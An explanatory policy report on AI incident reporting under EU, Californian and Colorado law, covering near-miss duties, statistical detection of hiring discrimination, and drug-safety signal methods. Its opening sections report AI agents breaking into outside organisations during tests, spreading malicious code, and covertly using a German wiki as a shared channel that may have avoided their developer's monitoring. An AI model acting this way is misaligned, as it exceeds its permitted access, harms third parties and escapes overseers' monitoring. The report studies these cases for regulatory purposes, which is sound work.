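Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own runs, according to Faegre Drinker, a law firm. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

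SB 53 probably did not require a report. There is no sign that anyone was hurt, and the deception clause fits even less well than in OpenAI's case, because if a configuration error gave the models access to the internet, they did not need to deceive anyone to get out. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold that California, New York and Illinois share.

Under the EU's rules, malicious code running on other organisations' computers looks like a cybersecurity breach that signatories to the Code must report within five days. Whether a report is required could differ from model to model, since the testing exemption is easiest to claim for a model that the company uses only internally. Anthropic has announced the incident publicly, but it may still have to file a formal report with the AI Office.

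A weakness of any deadline that runs from discovery is that it can start long after the incident. If a model broke into an organisation in April and its developer found out in late July, the deadline would start about three months after the break-in. A developer that never reviewed its logs might never have had to report anything. Anthropic's review therefore brought it bad publicity, and possibly legal duties, that a less careful company would have avoided.

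### OpenAI's agents on DseWiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language site, and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents acted in ways nobody intended. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters reporting that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

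Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the case to the EU. TNW, again citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a report but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published 11 days later, says that the company reported the Hugging Face attack but not the German site. Both outlets mention a Commission warning that incident reporting is not just a "tick-box" exercise, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant.

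OpenAI probably did not have to report the takeover. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The agents may also have run on an unreleased model, which would again raise the question of whether the testing exemption applies.

California's deception clause might fit DseWiki slightly better than it fits the Anthropic cases, because agents that move their conversations to an outside website may be avoiding their developer's monitoring. But they may just have found the site convenient, and 18,000 posts on a website are hard to hide. Even if the agents did intend to evade monitoring, a regulator would have to show that the evasion demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

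Within days, researchers reported a similar case from May, in which they said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the EU reporting duty as covering only events as grave as the Hugging Face attack. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

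The DseWiki case is probably the least harmful of the three, but other developers could learn a lot from how the agents found a shared channel, what they used it for and why OpenAI's monitoring didn't stop them. A rule based on harm would not require OpenAI to explain any of this.

### Would a near-miss duty do more harm than good?

Supporters of a duty to report near misses argue that these events reveal failures while there is still time to fix them. Critics reply that the duty would give regulators more reports than they could handle and make companies less willing to look for problems.

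A broad reporting duty could produce too many reports. AI agents often overstep their instructions, as the UK AI Security Institute's test runs showed. If 1% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed had contained an irregularity, a rule covering every irregularity would have produced about 1,400 reports from one company. A few officials could not read that many closely, and they might miss a serious escape among trivial ones.

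A short list of named events would largely solve this problem. If the law covered only cases where a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, the same review would have produced three reports, one for each organisation. The list could also include the three immediate conditions that Gomez and colleagues proposed. Those conditions alone might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI may have been able to shut its agents down as soon as it knew what they were doing.

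Any fixed list will miss new kinds of failure. The DseWiki takeover, for example, might not count as unauthorised entry if the site allowed anyone to post. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give a regulator limited power to revise what companies must report. They expect some events to become less important to report once they are well understood, so the regulator could also remove items from the list. They would judge events by how much they are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This test is a sensible guide for a regulator but too vague to be a legal trigger for a company.

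Lighter forms of reporting would reduce the burden further. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the company should send a simple notice first and the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, perhaps combined and anonymised. That would suit cases like DseWiki, but Gomez and colleagues criticise California's annual summary for combining and anonymising its data, because readers then cannot tell whether several incidents involved the same model.

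The objection about deterrence is harder to answer. Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, fears that companies will hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a forced shutdown (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). He would put rapid disclosure and joint repair ahead of other policy goals. His colleague Chris Parker compares the situation to product recalls, where a company sometimes knows of a defect that customers and regulators cannot see.

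Laseter's warning is a good reason to limit penalties, but the events of 2026 don't suggest that goodwill alone produces rapid disclosure. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and that Google told the public almost two months later, only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI finally told Australia's government about the breach of its systems by emailing a general public inbox. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most face the most scrutiny. A duty that applied to everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

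Protecting companies from penalties could remove much of their remaining fear of reporting. Gomez and colleagues note that aviation accident investigations do not assign blame. A near-miss law could go further and bar regulators from fining a company for what it promptly reports, while keeping fines for concealment. Victims such as Hugging Face should still be able to claim compensation, so companies would still have some reason to stay silent.

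Developers might also test less if they had to report every alarming result. Arnold and Llerena see this danger mainly where the duty to report depends on a risk assessment that the law does not require or sets no minimum standard for. A company can then avoid reporting by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements. For near misses, that could mean requiring developers to regularly search their test logs, using searches like the one Anthropic did in July, so that reports do not come only from the companies that search most thoroughly.

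Regular searches would also help find incidents that developers fail to notice. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it, and outside researchers found the agents on DseWiki. Even under a well-drafted duty to report near misses, OpenAI would not have filed a report until someone at the company knew what its agents had done.

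## Whether statistical discrimination can be reported as an incident

A biased hiring tool causes diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people that it shows up in group statistics but not in any single case. Each rejection looks like any other, so somebody has to compare many decisions to detect the discrimination. By contrast, a developer can search its logs and find the moment when an agent entered someone else's server.

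The argument against reporting statistical discrimination as an incident is that it is a property of the system, like a car's fuel consumption, and so belongs in an audit. On this view, an incident harms somebody at a particular time, and the harm has a causal link to the AI system. But a disparity builds up over months, nobody can name the people it harmed, and no single decision was clearly wrong.

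### 150 lost interviews and nobody to name

Suppose a hiring tool screens 5,000 applicants from group A and 5,000 equally qualified applicants from group B in a year. It picks 12% of group A (600 people) and 9% of group B (450 people) for interview. Group B's selection rate is 75% of group A's. A long-standing US guideline treats a ratio below four-fifths (80%) as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. If the tool had picked 12% of both groups, another 150 people from group B would have had an interview.

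The tool rejected 4,550 people from group B, 150 more than it would have at group A's rate. Nobody can say which 150 lost an interview because of the gap, and the chance that any one of the rejected applicants did is about 3%. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the test is whether the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction. The group as a whole clearly meets that test, but no applicant does individually, so an authority that applied it person by person would find no victims.

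The number of people harmed also depends on what would have happened under fair treatment. If the employers had only 1,050 interview slots, equal rates would have given each group 525, so group B lost 75 places rather than 150.

Luck is an unlikely explanation at this scale, since a fair tool would produce a gap this large about one time in a million. With fewer applicants it is much harder to tell. The standard calculation gives the number of applicants per group, n, that an analyst needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's "power"), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm about a fair tool:

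n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.12 − 0.09)² ≈ 1,630

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the two selection rates vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as wide takes roughly four times as many applicants.

If the 10,000 applicants are spread evenly over 25 employers, each employer has 200 from each group and interviews 24 from group A and 18 from group B. An employer that checked its own figures for the year would detect the gap about one time in six, and it would need about eight years to reach 1,630 applicants per group. The provider, which supplies all 25 employers, could reach that number in under four months if the employers shared their results.

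The four-fifths guideline is a poor substitute for this calculation. A two-point gap like the one described earlier, between selection rates of 30% and 28%, gives a ratio of 0.93 and passes easily, no matter how many people it affects.

### When a 15-day clock could start

Suppose the provider launches the tool on 1 January 2028, when Article 73 of the EU AI Act should apply to new hiring software, and applications arrive evenly over the year. The provider first compares the two groups in July and finishes ruling out explanations other than discrimination in September.

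| Possible starting point | Date | Interviews lost so far (estimate) | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool makes its first decisions | 1 January | 0 | 16 January |
| A check would have an 80% chance of finding the gap | 28 April | 49 | 13 May |
| The provider compares the groups and sees the gap | 10 July | 79 | 25 July |
| The provider rules out other explanations | 12 September | 105 | 27 September |

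The 15 days run from awareness of the incident, which rules out January and April, because nobody knew of the gap then.

The provider would probably argue for September or later. In EU discrimination law, an employer can justify a practice that disadvantages one group if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means, so a gap alone does not establish an infringement. Applied consistently, this argument would delay the report until a court had ruled. July is more sensible, because the provider could send an incomplete first report by 25 July and its explanation later. But under Article 73, a reasonable likelihood is enough only for causation, not for whether anyone broke the law, so the provider's argument has some basis.

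The objection that an incident needs a named victim is weaker. Under Article 3(49)(c), the infringement of rights is itself the harm, and the same article covers environmental damage, which often has no individual victim either. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", which answers the objection about time. A disparity can therefore fit the legal definitions, though they give little guidance on how large it has to be.

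The Commission's examples of recruitment and credit systems that exclude whole groups help only with the crudest cases. A rule that excludes a whole group has a start date, the day it went live, and a pair of matched applications can expose it. The hiring tool did not exclude group B, since 450 people from that group got interviews. The Commission's example of a lending model that relies on postcodes is closer to the hiring tool's case.

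The scale of harm required is just as uncertain. The draft generally advises taking the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm into account when judging seriousness, but it gives no number of people. The harm is 150 lost interviews across the whole tool, or six at each employer. Authorities should count by tool, because otherwise a provider with many small customers would never have to report.

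### Who could become aware of the gap

Comparing groups requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, and EU law normally restricts the use of such data. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act let companies process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers of high-risk systems may do so only where strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

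This permits a provider to compare the groups but doesn't require it to. A provider that never compares them has nothing to report, just like a developer that never searches its test logs. But nobody outside the company can see a gap of three percentage points between the groups, whereas the victim of an escaped agent may notice the break-in.

Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may be unable to detect diffuse harm, in which case only reports from affected people can reveal it. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People are good at noticing that a service has stopped working, but a rejected applicant's report becomes useful only when it is considered together with many others.

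### Testing whether one group complains too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine individual reports. People who think a particular system has treated them badly submit reports that include details such as their age, sex and race. The administrator then checks whether any group files more than its share of the reports.

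For each group, μ is its share of the reports and μ₀ its share of everyone who dealt with the system. The test looks for strong evidence that

μ > β × μ₀

where β is a multiple that the administrator picks. If women under 25 make up 2% of a bank's loan applicants and β is 1.5, the test flags them once the evidence is strong that they account for more than 3% of complaints.

Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator wants to check after each. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable here, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a "significant" result by luck. One version of the test counts the group's reports and requires a margin wide enough to allow for repeated checks. Another tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. If the group's share is not above β × μ₀, the bets are fair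 at best, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290. If there are 29 groups and each has an alarm set at $290, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the test runs.

A group can file a disproportionate number of complaints without being harmed more often, since some groups may complain more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore compare the number of reports per actual harm in each group with the average for the whole population. If no group's figure is more than b times the average, a flagged group suffers harm at least β/b times as often as the population as a whole. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The administrator has to assume a value for b, because it can't be determined from the reports.

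One can also estimate the group's absolute rate of harm. Let t be how often harmed members of the group report, and f how often unharmed members do, each as a multiple of the population's average reporting rate. The share of the group that was harmed is then at least (β − f) / (t − f). If β is 1.5, t is 2 and f is 1, at least half the group was harmed. Again, t and f have to come from a source other than the reports.

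### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first ran the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from the US government's vaccine database in the order it had received them. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. The researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for, although published case studies might have pointed an administrator to it at the time.

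The mortgage experiment is closer to AI discrimination. It used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so the team simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those with the worst finances did. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, those with the worst finances complained most.

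The betting test needed the following number of complaints, on average, to flag its first group:

| β | Healthy finances complain most | Everyone refused complains | Worst finances complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The figure of 16,425 is an average over 99 of 100 runs, because one run never raised an alarm within 40,000 complaints. The simpler counting test, in its strictly valid form, needed 2,002 complaints where the betting test needed 638. An administrator can rerun the test with different values of β without invalidating it, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and increasing it.

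With β at 1.2, the groups that the betting test flagged first actually faced 1.65 to 1.70 times the average risk, which is better than the theory guarantees. When the applicants with the worst finances complained most, one group filed 2.7 times as many complaints per real harm as the average. Guaranteeing that every flagged group faced at least 20% more risk than average would then require a β of 3.24, but the experiment only tested values up to 1.8. The test may have done well partly because the disparities in these records were large.

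### Why the test would struggle with the hiring tool

In the hiring example, the test result depends heavily on who complains. If every rejected applicant does, group B files 4,550 of 8,950 reports, or 50.8%. Its share of applicants is 50%, so the ratio is 1.02, and a test with β at 1.1 or higher should almost never flag the group. Rejection is so common in both groups that they file similar numbers of reports even though their success rates differ.

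The counting test does better if only people with good reason to complain do so. Suppose 750 applicants in each group are well qualified, and the tool picks only from among them. It rejects 150 qualified people from group A and 300 from group B. If all 450 complain, group B files two-thirds of the reports. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the test needs about 290 reports from group B to raise the alarm if β is 1.1 and about 313 if β is 1.2, so 300 reports would be enough only at the lower β.

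Now suppose a tenth of the unqualified applicants complain too. That adds 425 reports from each group, and group B's share falls to 56%. The test at 1.1 would require about 788 reports from group B, but there would be only 725. Job applicants are less able than borrowers to judge whether they deserved to be rejected, because they rarely know how they compare with the competition, while borrowers can compare their debts with their income.

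The test also requires data on who applied. For the hiring tool, only the employers and perhaps the provider have that data, and they also know whom the tool selected. An authority that can obtain the applicant data could probably obtain the selection data too and measure the gap directly. Complaints are more useful for deciding which of many tools to examine first and for revealing problems that nobody thought to measure.

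*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) develops this broader use. It proposes channels in which everyone affected by one system can report on it, and somebody acts once a pattern emerges. The developer could run the channel, as could a business that uses the system or an outsider, such as a non-profit that collects complaints from a bank's loan applicants. The paper found no such channel in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases cannot fill the gap because they collect separate news events about many different systems, which together show little about how any one system behaves.

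Social media posts sometimes serve as informal incident reports. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after users began posting examples of the chatbot flattering them and endorsing conspiracy theories. Those examples spread because they were funny or alarming, but a slightly lower interview rate for one group would not spread this way.

### Colorado's duty to notify

Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, a developer had to disclose known risks of discrimination to the state's attorney general and to deployers within 90 days of discovering them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Because discovery triggered the duty, the law did not have to define when a disparity becomes an incident. Under a similar duty, the provider in the example would have had until 8 October 2028 to disclose the gap it found on 10 July.

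Colorado's 90-day deadline is slower than the EU's 15 days, but its trigger suits diffuse harm better because a known risk was enough, even if the developer could not identify a victim or a date. Both the state and the 25 employers would have heard about the problem, and each employer could have stopped using the tool.

Requiring companies to report discrimination only after they discover it still gives them a reason not to look. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the 2024 law also required annual impact assessments. This partly addressed the problem, since a company that has to examine its system every year will find it harder to remain ignorant, though much depends on whether the assessment compares actual outcomes by group.

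None of this was ever put into practice. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the compliance date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis and the attorney general urged lawmakers to amend requirements they considered burdensome, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. Elon Musk's xAI then sued to block the law, claiming among other things that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination, CFO Dive reports.

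The replacement law drops the 90-day disclosure and the annual assessments. Companies must instead tell consumers when they use automated tools in important decisions, and deployers must keep proof of compliance for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Rejected applicants will therefore be more likely to learn that software took part in the decision, but not whether it favoured another group.

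The repeal shows that the duty was unpopular, but the duty might still have worked. The complaint about vagueness deserves an answer, because a company needs to know which gaps it must report. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, a bill to amend the 2024 law, proposed to define algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that violates existing law. That definition is clearer, but it makes the duty depend on a legal conclusion that a company's lawyers will be slow to reach. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply. The law could require notice when a gap is too large to be explained by chance and also exceeds a set size, measured both as a ratio and as a number of people, so that the tool with the 0.93 ratio would still be covered.

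### Publishing outcomes on a fixed date

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, US mortgage lenders give the government data on loan applications, including the applicant's race, sex and age and whether the lender made the loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the data every year. Lenders report on a fixed schedule, so nobody has to discover a problem or decide that an incident has occurred.

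Dai and colleagues took their mortgage records from this source. Two journalists, Martinez and Kirchner, had already used the 2019 data to show that substantial racial disparities in loan approvals remained after they controlled for applicants' finances. They did not need complaints or the lenders' cooperation.

A lender can always reply that the public data omits something it took into account, so published figures rarely settle whether a gap is unlawful. The figures also come out late, with a delay that Dai and colleagues put at two years. With that delay, the hiring tool's figures for 2028 would come out at the end of 2030, by which time another 300 people might have lost interviews.

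Small samples can also make a fair tool look discriminatory. Suppose an employer using a fair tool has 200 applicants a year from each group, with an underlying selection rate of 10.5% for both. In roughly four years out of ten, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance. If every small employer published its own figures, many would face undeserved accusations. With 5,000 applicants per group, a fair tool would almost never fail the four-fifths guideline. The provider should therefore combine the results from all its customers and report them for each version of the tool, and for each type of job where there are enough applicants.

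The first filing could go to a regulator in confidence and be published later, which would remove most of the delay. For the hiring tool, a filing at the end of June 2028 would cover about 2,500 applicants from each group. By then about 75 people would have lost interviews, and the filing would have about a 93% chance of revealing the gap even if none of them had complained.

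## Finding patterns in many reports: lessons from drug safety

Complaints from individuals, urgent reports of single events and filings on fixed dates each reveal problems that the others miss. Drug regulators use all three because medicines cause both common side effects and reactions so rare that a clinical trial will probably not include one. Their field, pharmacovigilance, depends on finding signals, which the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* defines as information on an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that needs further investigation. The patient's illness or another medicine could also be responsible, so a signal does not prove that the medicine caused the event.

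### From a patient's report to a new warning

Patients and health professionals in Europe can voluntarily report a suspected reaction to their national regulator or to the company that sells the medicine, according to *EudraVigilance*, a guide from the patient education programme EUPATI. Companies must report serious reactions from anywhere in the world within 15 days, and non-serious ones from the European Economic Area within 90 days. During clinical trials, sponsors report suspected reactions that are both serious and unexpected, meaning that the existing information on the drug does not describe them. Regulators call urgent reports of this kind expedited reports.

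Companies also write periodic reports that summarise what they have learned about a medicine's safety over a fixed interval. The agency's safety committee uses them to check whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Regulators can therefore notice if a mild, well-known side effect becomes more common, even though it needs no emergency procedure.

The individual reports all go into one database, EudraVigilance. It received 1,765,581 reports on authorised medicines in 2025, about a quarter of them non-serious, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Because many were follow-ups, they concerned about 1.13 million separate cases. Nobody could read that many closely, so software produces statistical summaries for each substance every one, three or six months. Agency staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail that year.

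A reviewer must then check whether the suspected reaction is new and whether the reports are good enough to support it. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (2024), Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues stress that this means reading the case narratives, which describe the patient's history and when the symptoms began. The narratives may show that a striking pattern in a table comes from patients who were already ill.

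The safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals in 2025, 33 from the agency and 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 had led to new product information and one to a formal review of the medicine. The committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and was still evaluating 21. It can also ask a company to run a study or include more data in its next periodic report, so urgent reports can affect what routine reports contain.

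From 2018 to 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which companies searched EudraVigilance for signals about a limited list of substances. They submitted 61 notifications, and regulators confirmed one. Regulators were already screening the same data, so there may have been little left to find. Still, the result supports having a public body pool and analyse AI reports instead of relying on each developer to do it.

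### Comparing one product with all the others

The test for group disparities described earlier asks who complains about a system. Drug screening asks what people complain about, and whether that complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. Analysts call this disproportionality analysis. It starts from a table with two rows and two columns of counts:

| | Event of interest | All other events | Total |
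|---|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b | a + b |
| All other products | c | d | c + d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the product's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Cutroneo and colleagues give the usual screening thresholds as a ratio of at least 2, a chi-square value of at least 4, and at least three reports. The chi-square value measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product and the event were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a value of 4 or more would occur slightly less than 5% of the time.

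Suppose an AI regulator has received 1,000 reports about one chatbot, of which 30 concern self-harm, and 50,000 reports about all other AI products, of which 200 concern self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other AI products | 200 | 49,800 | 50,000 |

Self-harm makes up 3% of the chatbot's reports and 0.4% of all other reports, so the PRR is 7.5. The chi-square value is about 142, far above the threshold. Nine self-harm reports would have been enough to pass all three tests. With eight, the PRR would have been exactly 2, but the chi-square value would have been too low.

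Many analysts set a threshold for the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval instead of for the ratio itself. For the chatbot, this lower bound is about 5.1. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes that the lower bound works better alone than combined with a minimum ratio. Requiring it to be above 1 is enough, because a stricter rule could miss reactions that a medicine makes only somewhat more likely. To reduce false alarms, the guideline says it is better to raise the minimum number of reports.

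A PRR of 7.5 does not mean that the chatbot's users are 7.5 times as likely to harm themselves. If another 9,000 people reported the chatbot for billing errors, self-harm would make up 0.3% of its reports and the PRR would fall to 0.75, although the same 30 people came to harm. A regulator that accepts complaints of every kind would have to separate injuries from the rest before calculating PRRs. Drug regulators do something similar by concentrating on a list of medically important events.

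The method also misses many important reactions. A retrospective test on EudraVigilance data from 2003 to 2007 covered 405 important reactions that regulators had added to product information. Screening by PRR identified 217 of them earlier than the standard methods and 79 later, and it never flagged the other 109. Staff would have had to investigate about seven statistical alarms for each reaction it caught early. Screening is still useful, but only if somebody has time to follow up the alarms.

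### When there is only one report

Small counts produce wild ratios, so analysts often use a measure called the information component, which pulls them towards zero. It needs the number of reports that would be expected if product and event were unrelated:

expected = (reports on the product × reports of the event) ÷ all reports

A common version, which *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* applies to cancer drugs, is:

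information component = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

A value of 0 means the event was reported as often as expected, 1 means twice as often, and 2 means four times as often. Adding 0.5 to both counts is a simple form of Bayesian shrinkage. It pulls the value toward 0, which represents no link between product and event, and its effect weakens as reports accumulate. *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors* notes that the purpose is to reduce false alarms.

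The chatbot has 30 self-harm reports, compared with an expected number of about 4.5. Shrinkage barely changes the base-2 logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio, from 2.7 to 2.6, because 30 reports are enough for a fairly stable estimate.

Now suppose the database holds 50,000 reports, of which 100 concern a newly released model. Five of the 50,000 describe an AI system giving expert help with a biological weapon, and one of those five concerns the new model. The expected number of such reports for the new model is 100 × 5 ÷ 50,000 = 0.01. Without shrinkage, the value is log₂(1 ÷ 0.01), or about 6.6, which corresponds to 100 times the expected number. With shrinkage, it is log₂(1.5 ÷ 0.51), or about 1.6, which corresponds to only about three times.

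The lower bound of the information component, which analysts normally require to be above zero, makes the single report look weaker still:

lower bound = information component − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For one report, the bound is 1.6 − 2.7 − 1.1, or about −2.2. With one or two reports, it is always negative, however small the expected number. A third report about the new model would raise it to about 0.7.

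Waiting for a third report is sensible for a rash or a headache, since a lone report is often a coincidence. It would be dangerous in a weapons case, because the regulator would ignore the first two warnings and might not get a third in time.

Drug regulators keep a list of designated medical events, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. The European Medicines Agency describes the list as a "safety net", and reviewers give reports of these events special attention whatever the statistics show. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Because such events are so often caused by medicines, even one report is good evidence that a medicine was responsible.

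The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. The agency's guideline also warns that prioritizing every report that mentions a death could produce many false alarms, because sick people die for many reasons.

The same distinction would suit AI. Somebody could always review events on the short list of reportable near misses suggested earlier, such as break-ins by AI agents, since nobody needs a statistical test to show that AI was involved. Suicide is much more common and usually has nothing to do with a chatbot, so comparing products is more useful there. But an AI report can include the whole conversation, and a reviewer can see from one transcript whether a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself.

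The agency revises its list based on experience. An AI regulator would have to do so more often because it would start with much less experience.

### What distorts the counts

Under-reporting distorts the ratio least when it affects every product and event equally. If only a tenth of the reports in the chatbot example had arrived, the regulator would have three self-harm reports out of 100 for the chatbot and 20 out of 5,000 for the rest. The PRR would still be 7.5, and the chatbot would narrowly pass the usual thresholds. But the lower bound of the information component would fall from about 2.0 to −0.2, so a regulator using that measure would miss the signal. Uneven under-reporting is worse because it changes the ratio.

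Publicity is one cause of uneven reporting. Suppose four of a chatbot's 1,000 reports concern self-harm, which is the average rate, and then a widely covered lawsuit prompts users to report eight older cases. The chatbot now has 12 self-harm reports out of 1,008. Its PRR rises from 1 to 3 and it passes all three thresholds, though it is no more dangerous than before. The agency's guideline lists duplicate reports, sudden increases in use, and publicity about unfounded safety concerns among the reasons reports can increase without a new safety problem.

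The opposite error is masking, in which other products' reports hide a signal. Suppose a rival companion app adds 10,000 reports to the database, 1,000 of them about self-harm. The comparison group now has 1,200 self-harm reports out of 60,000, or 2%, and the first chatbot's PRR falls from 7.5 to 1.5. Analysts could then overlook the first chatbot because an even larger share of the rival's reports involve self-harm. They can limit the problem by comparing similar products separately or by leaving out the dominant one, though smaller comparison groups bring back the problem of low counts.

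None of these calculations includes the number of people who used the product. A hundred reports from 10,000 users and a hundred from ten million look the same in the database. Disproportionality analysis partly avoids this problem by comparing shares of reports, but a regulator can't use those shares to estimate how many users are likely to come to harm or to determine whether the risk to each user is rising.

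### Products that change without notice

Applying these methods to AI requires knowing which product each report is about. For medicines, staff match each report to a product using the EU's register, which has more than 1.4 million entries. The OECD's common form for AI incidents doesn't require the name of the system. Users will also rarely know which version answered a question, since a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

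Versions of the same product can differ greatly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates from OpenAI's published test results on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable answers about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Two reports about ChatGPT, one from June and one from November, might therefore be about models with very different faults.

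Pooling the versions can hide the cause of a signal. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 reports on the chatbot, including 24 of the 30 self-harm reports, concern a version that was online for only a few weeks. Against the same comparison group, that version has a PRR of 20, while the other versions combined have a PRR of 2.1. Without version numbers, the regulator sees only the overall ratio of 7.5 and might restrict a product that the developer has already largely repaired.

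A manufacturing defect can make a medicine dangerous for a limited time, roughly as a faulty update can make an AI system dangerous until it is fixed. The European Medicines Agency suggests looking for sudden increases in a product's reports, though it cautions that few studies have tested this approach. For an AI system, the regulator could compare reports from before and after each update if the developer disclosed the dates. The monthly checks that researchers have tested for medicines might be too slow for AI, but drug regulators already screen reports more often during intensive vaccination campaigns.

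Masking may also be worse for AI, because many products can run on the same underlying model. A fault in that model appears in reports on both the product under review and the products it is compared with, so an analyst who compares only products would see nothing unusual. The remedy is to repeat the analysis by model, which requires companies to disclose whose model they use.

AI regulators could have better data on product use than drug regulators do. A drug company doesn't see each patient take a pill, but conversations with an online chatbot pass through the operator's servers, so the operator can count them and can often tell which version of the model each one used. Operators usually keep this information private.

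### Estimating harm and use separately

*A pragmatic classification framework* tries to correct for use with the public data available now. An analyst first defines a question by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the trends in harm and in exposure separately. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends place the problem in one of four categories:

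| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the analyst declares the question unclassifiable.

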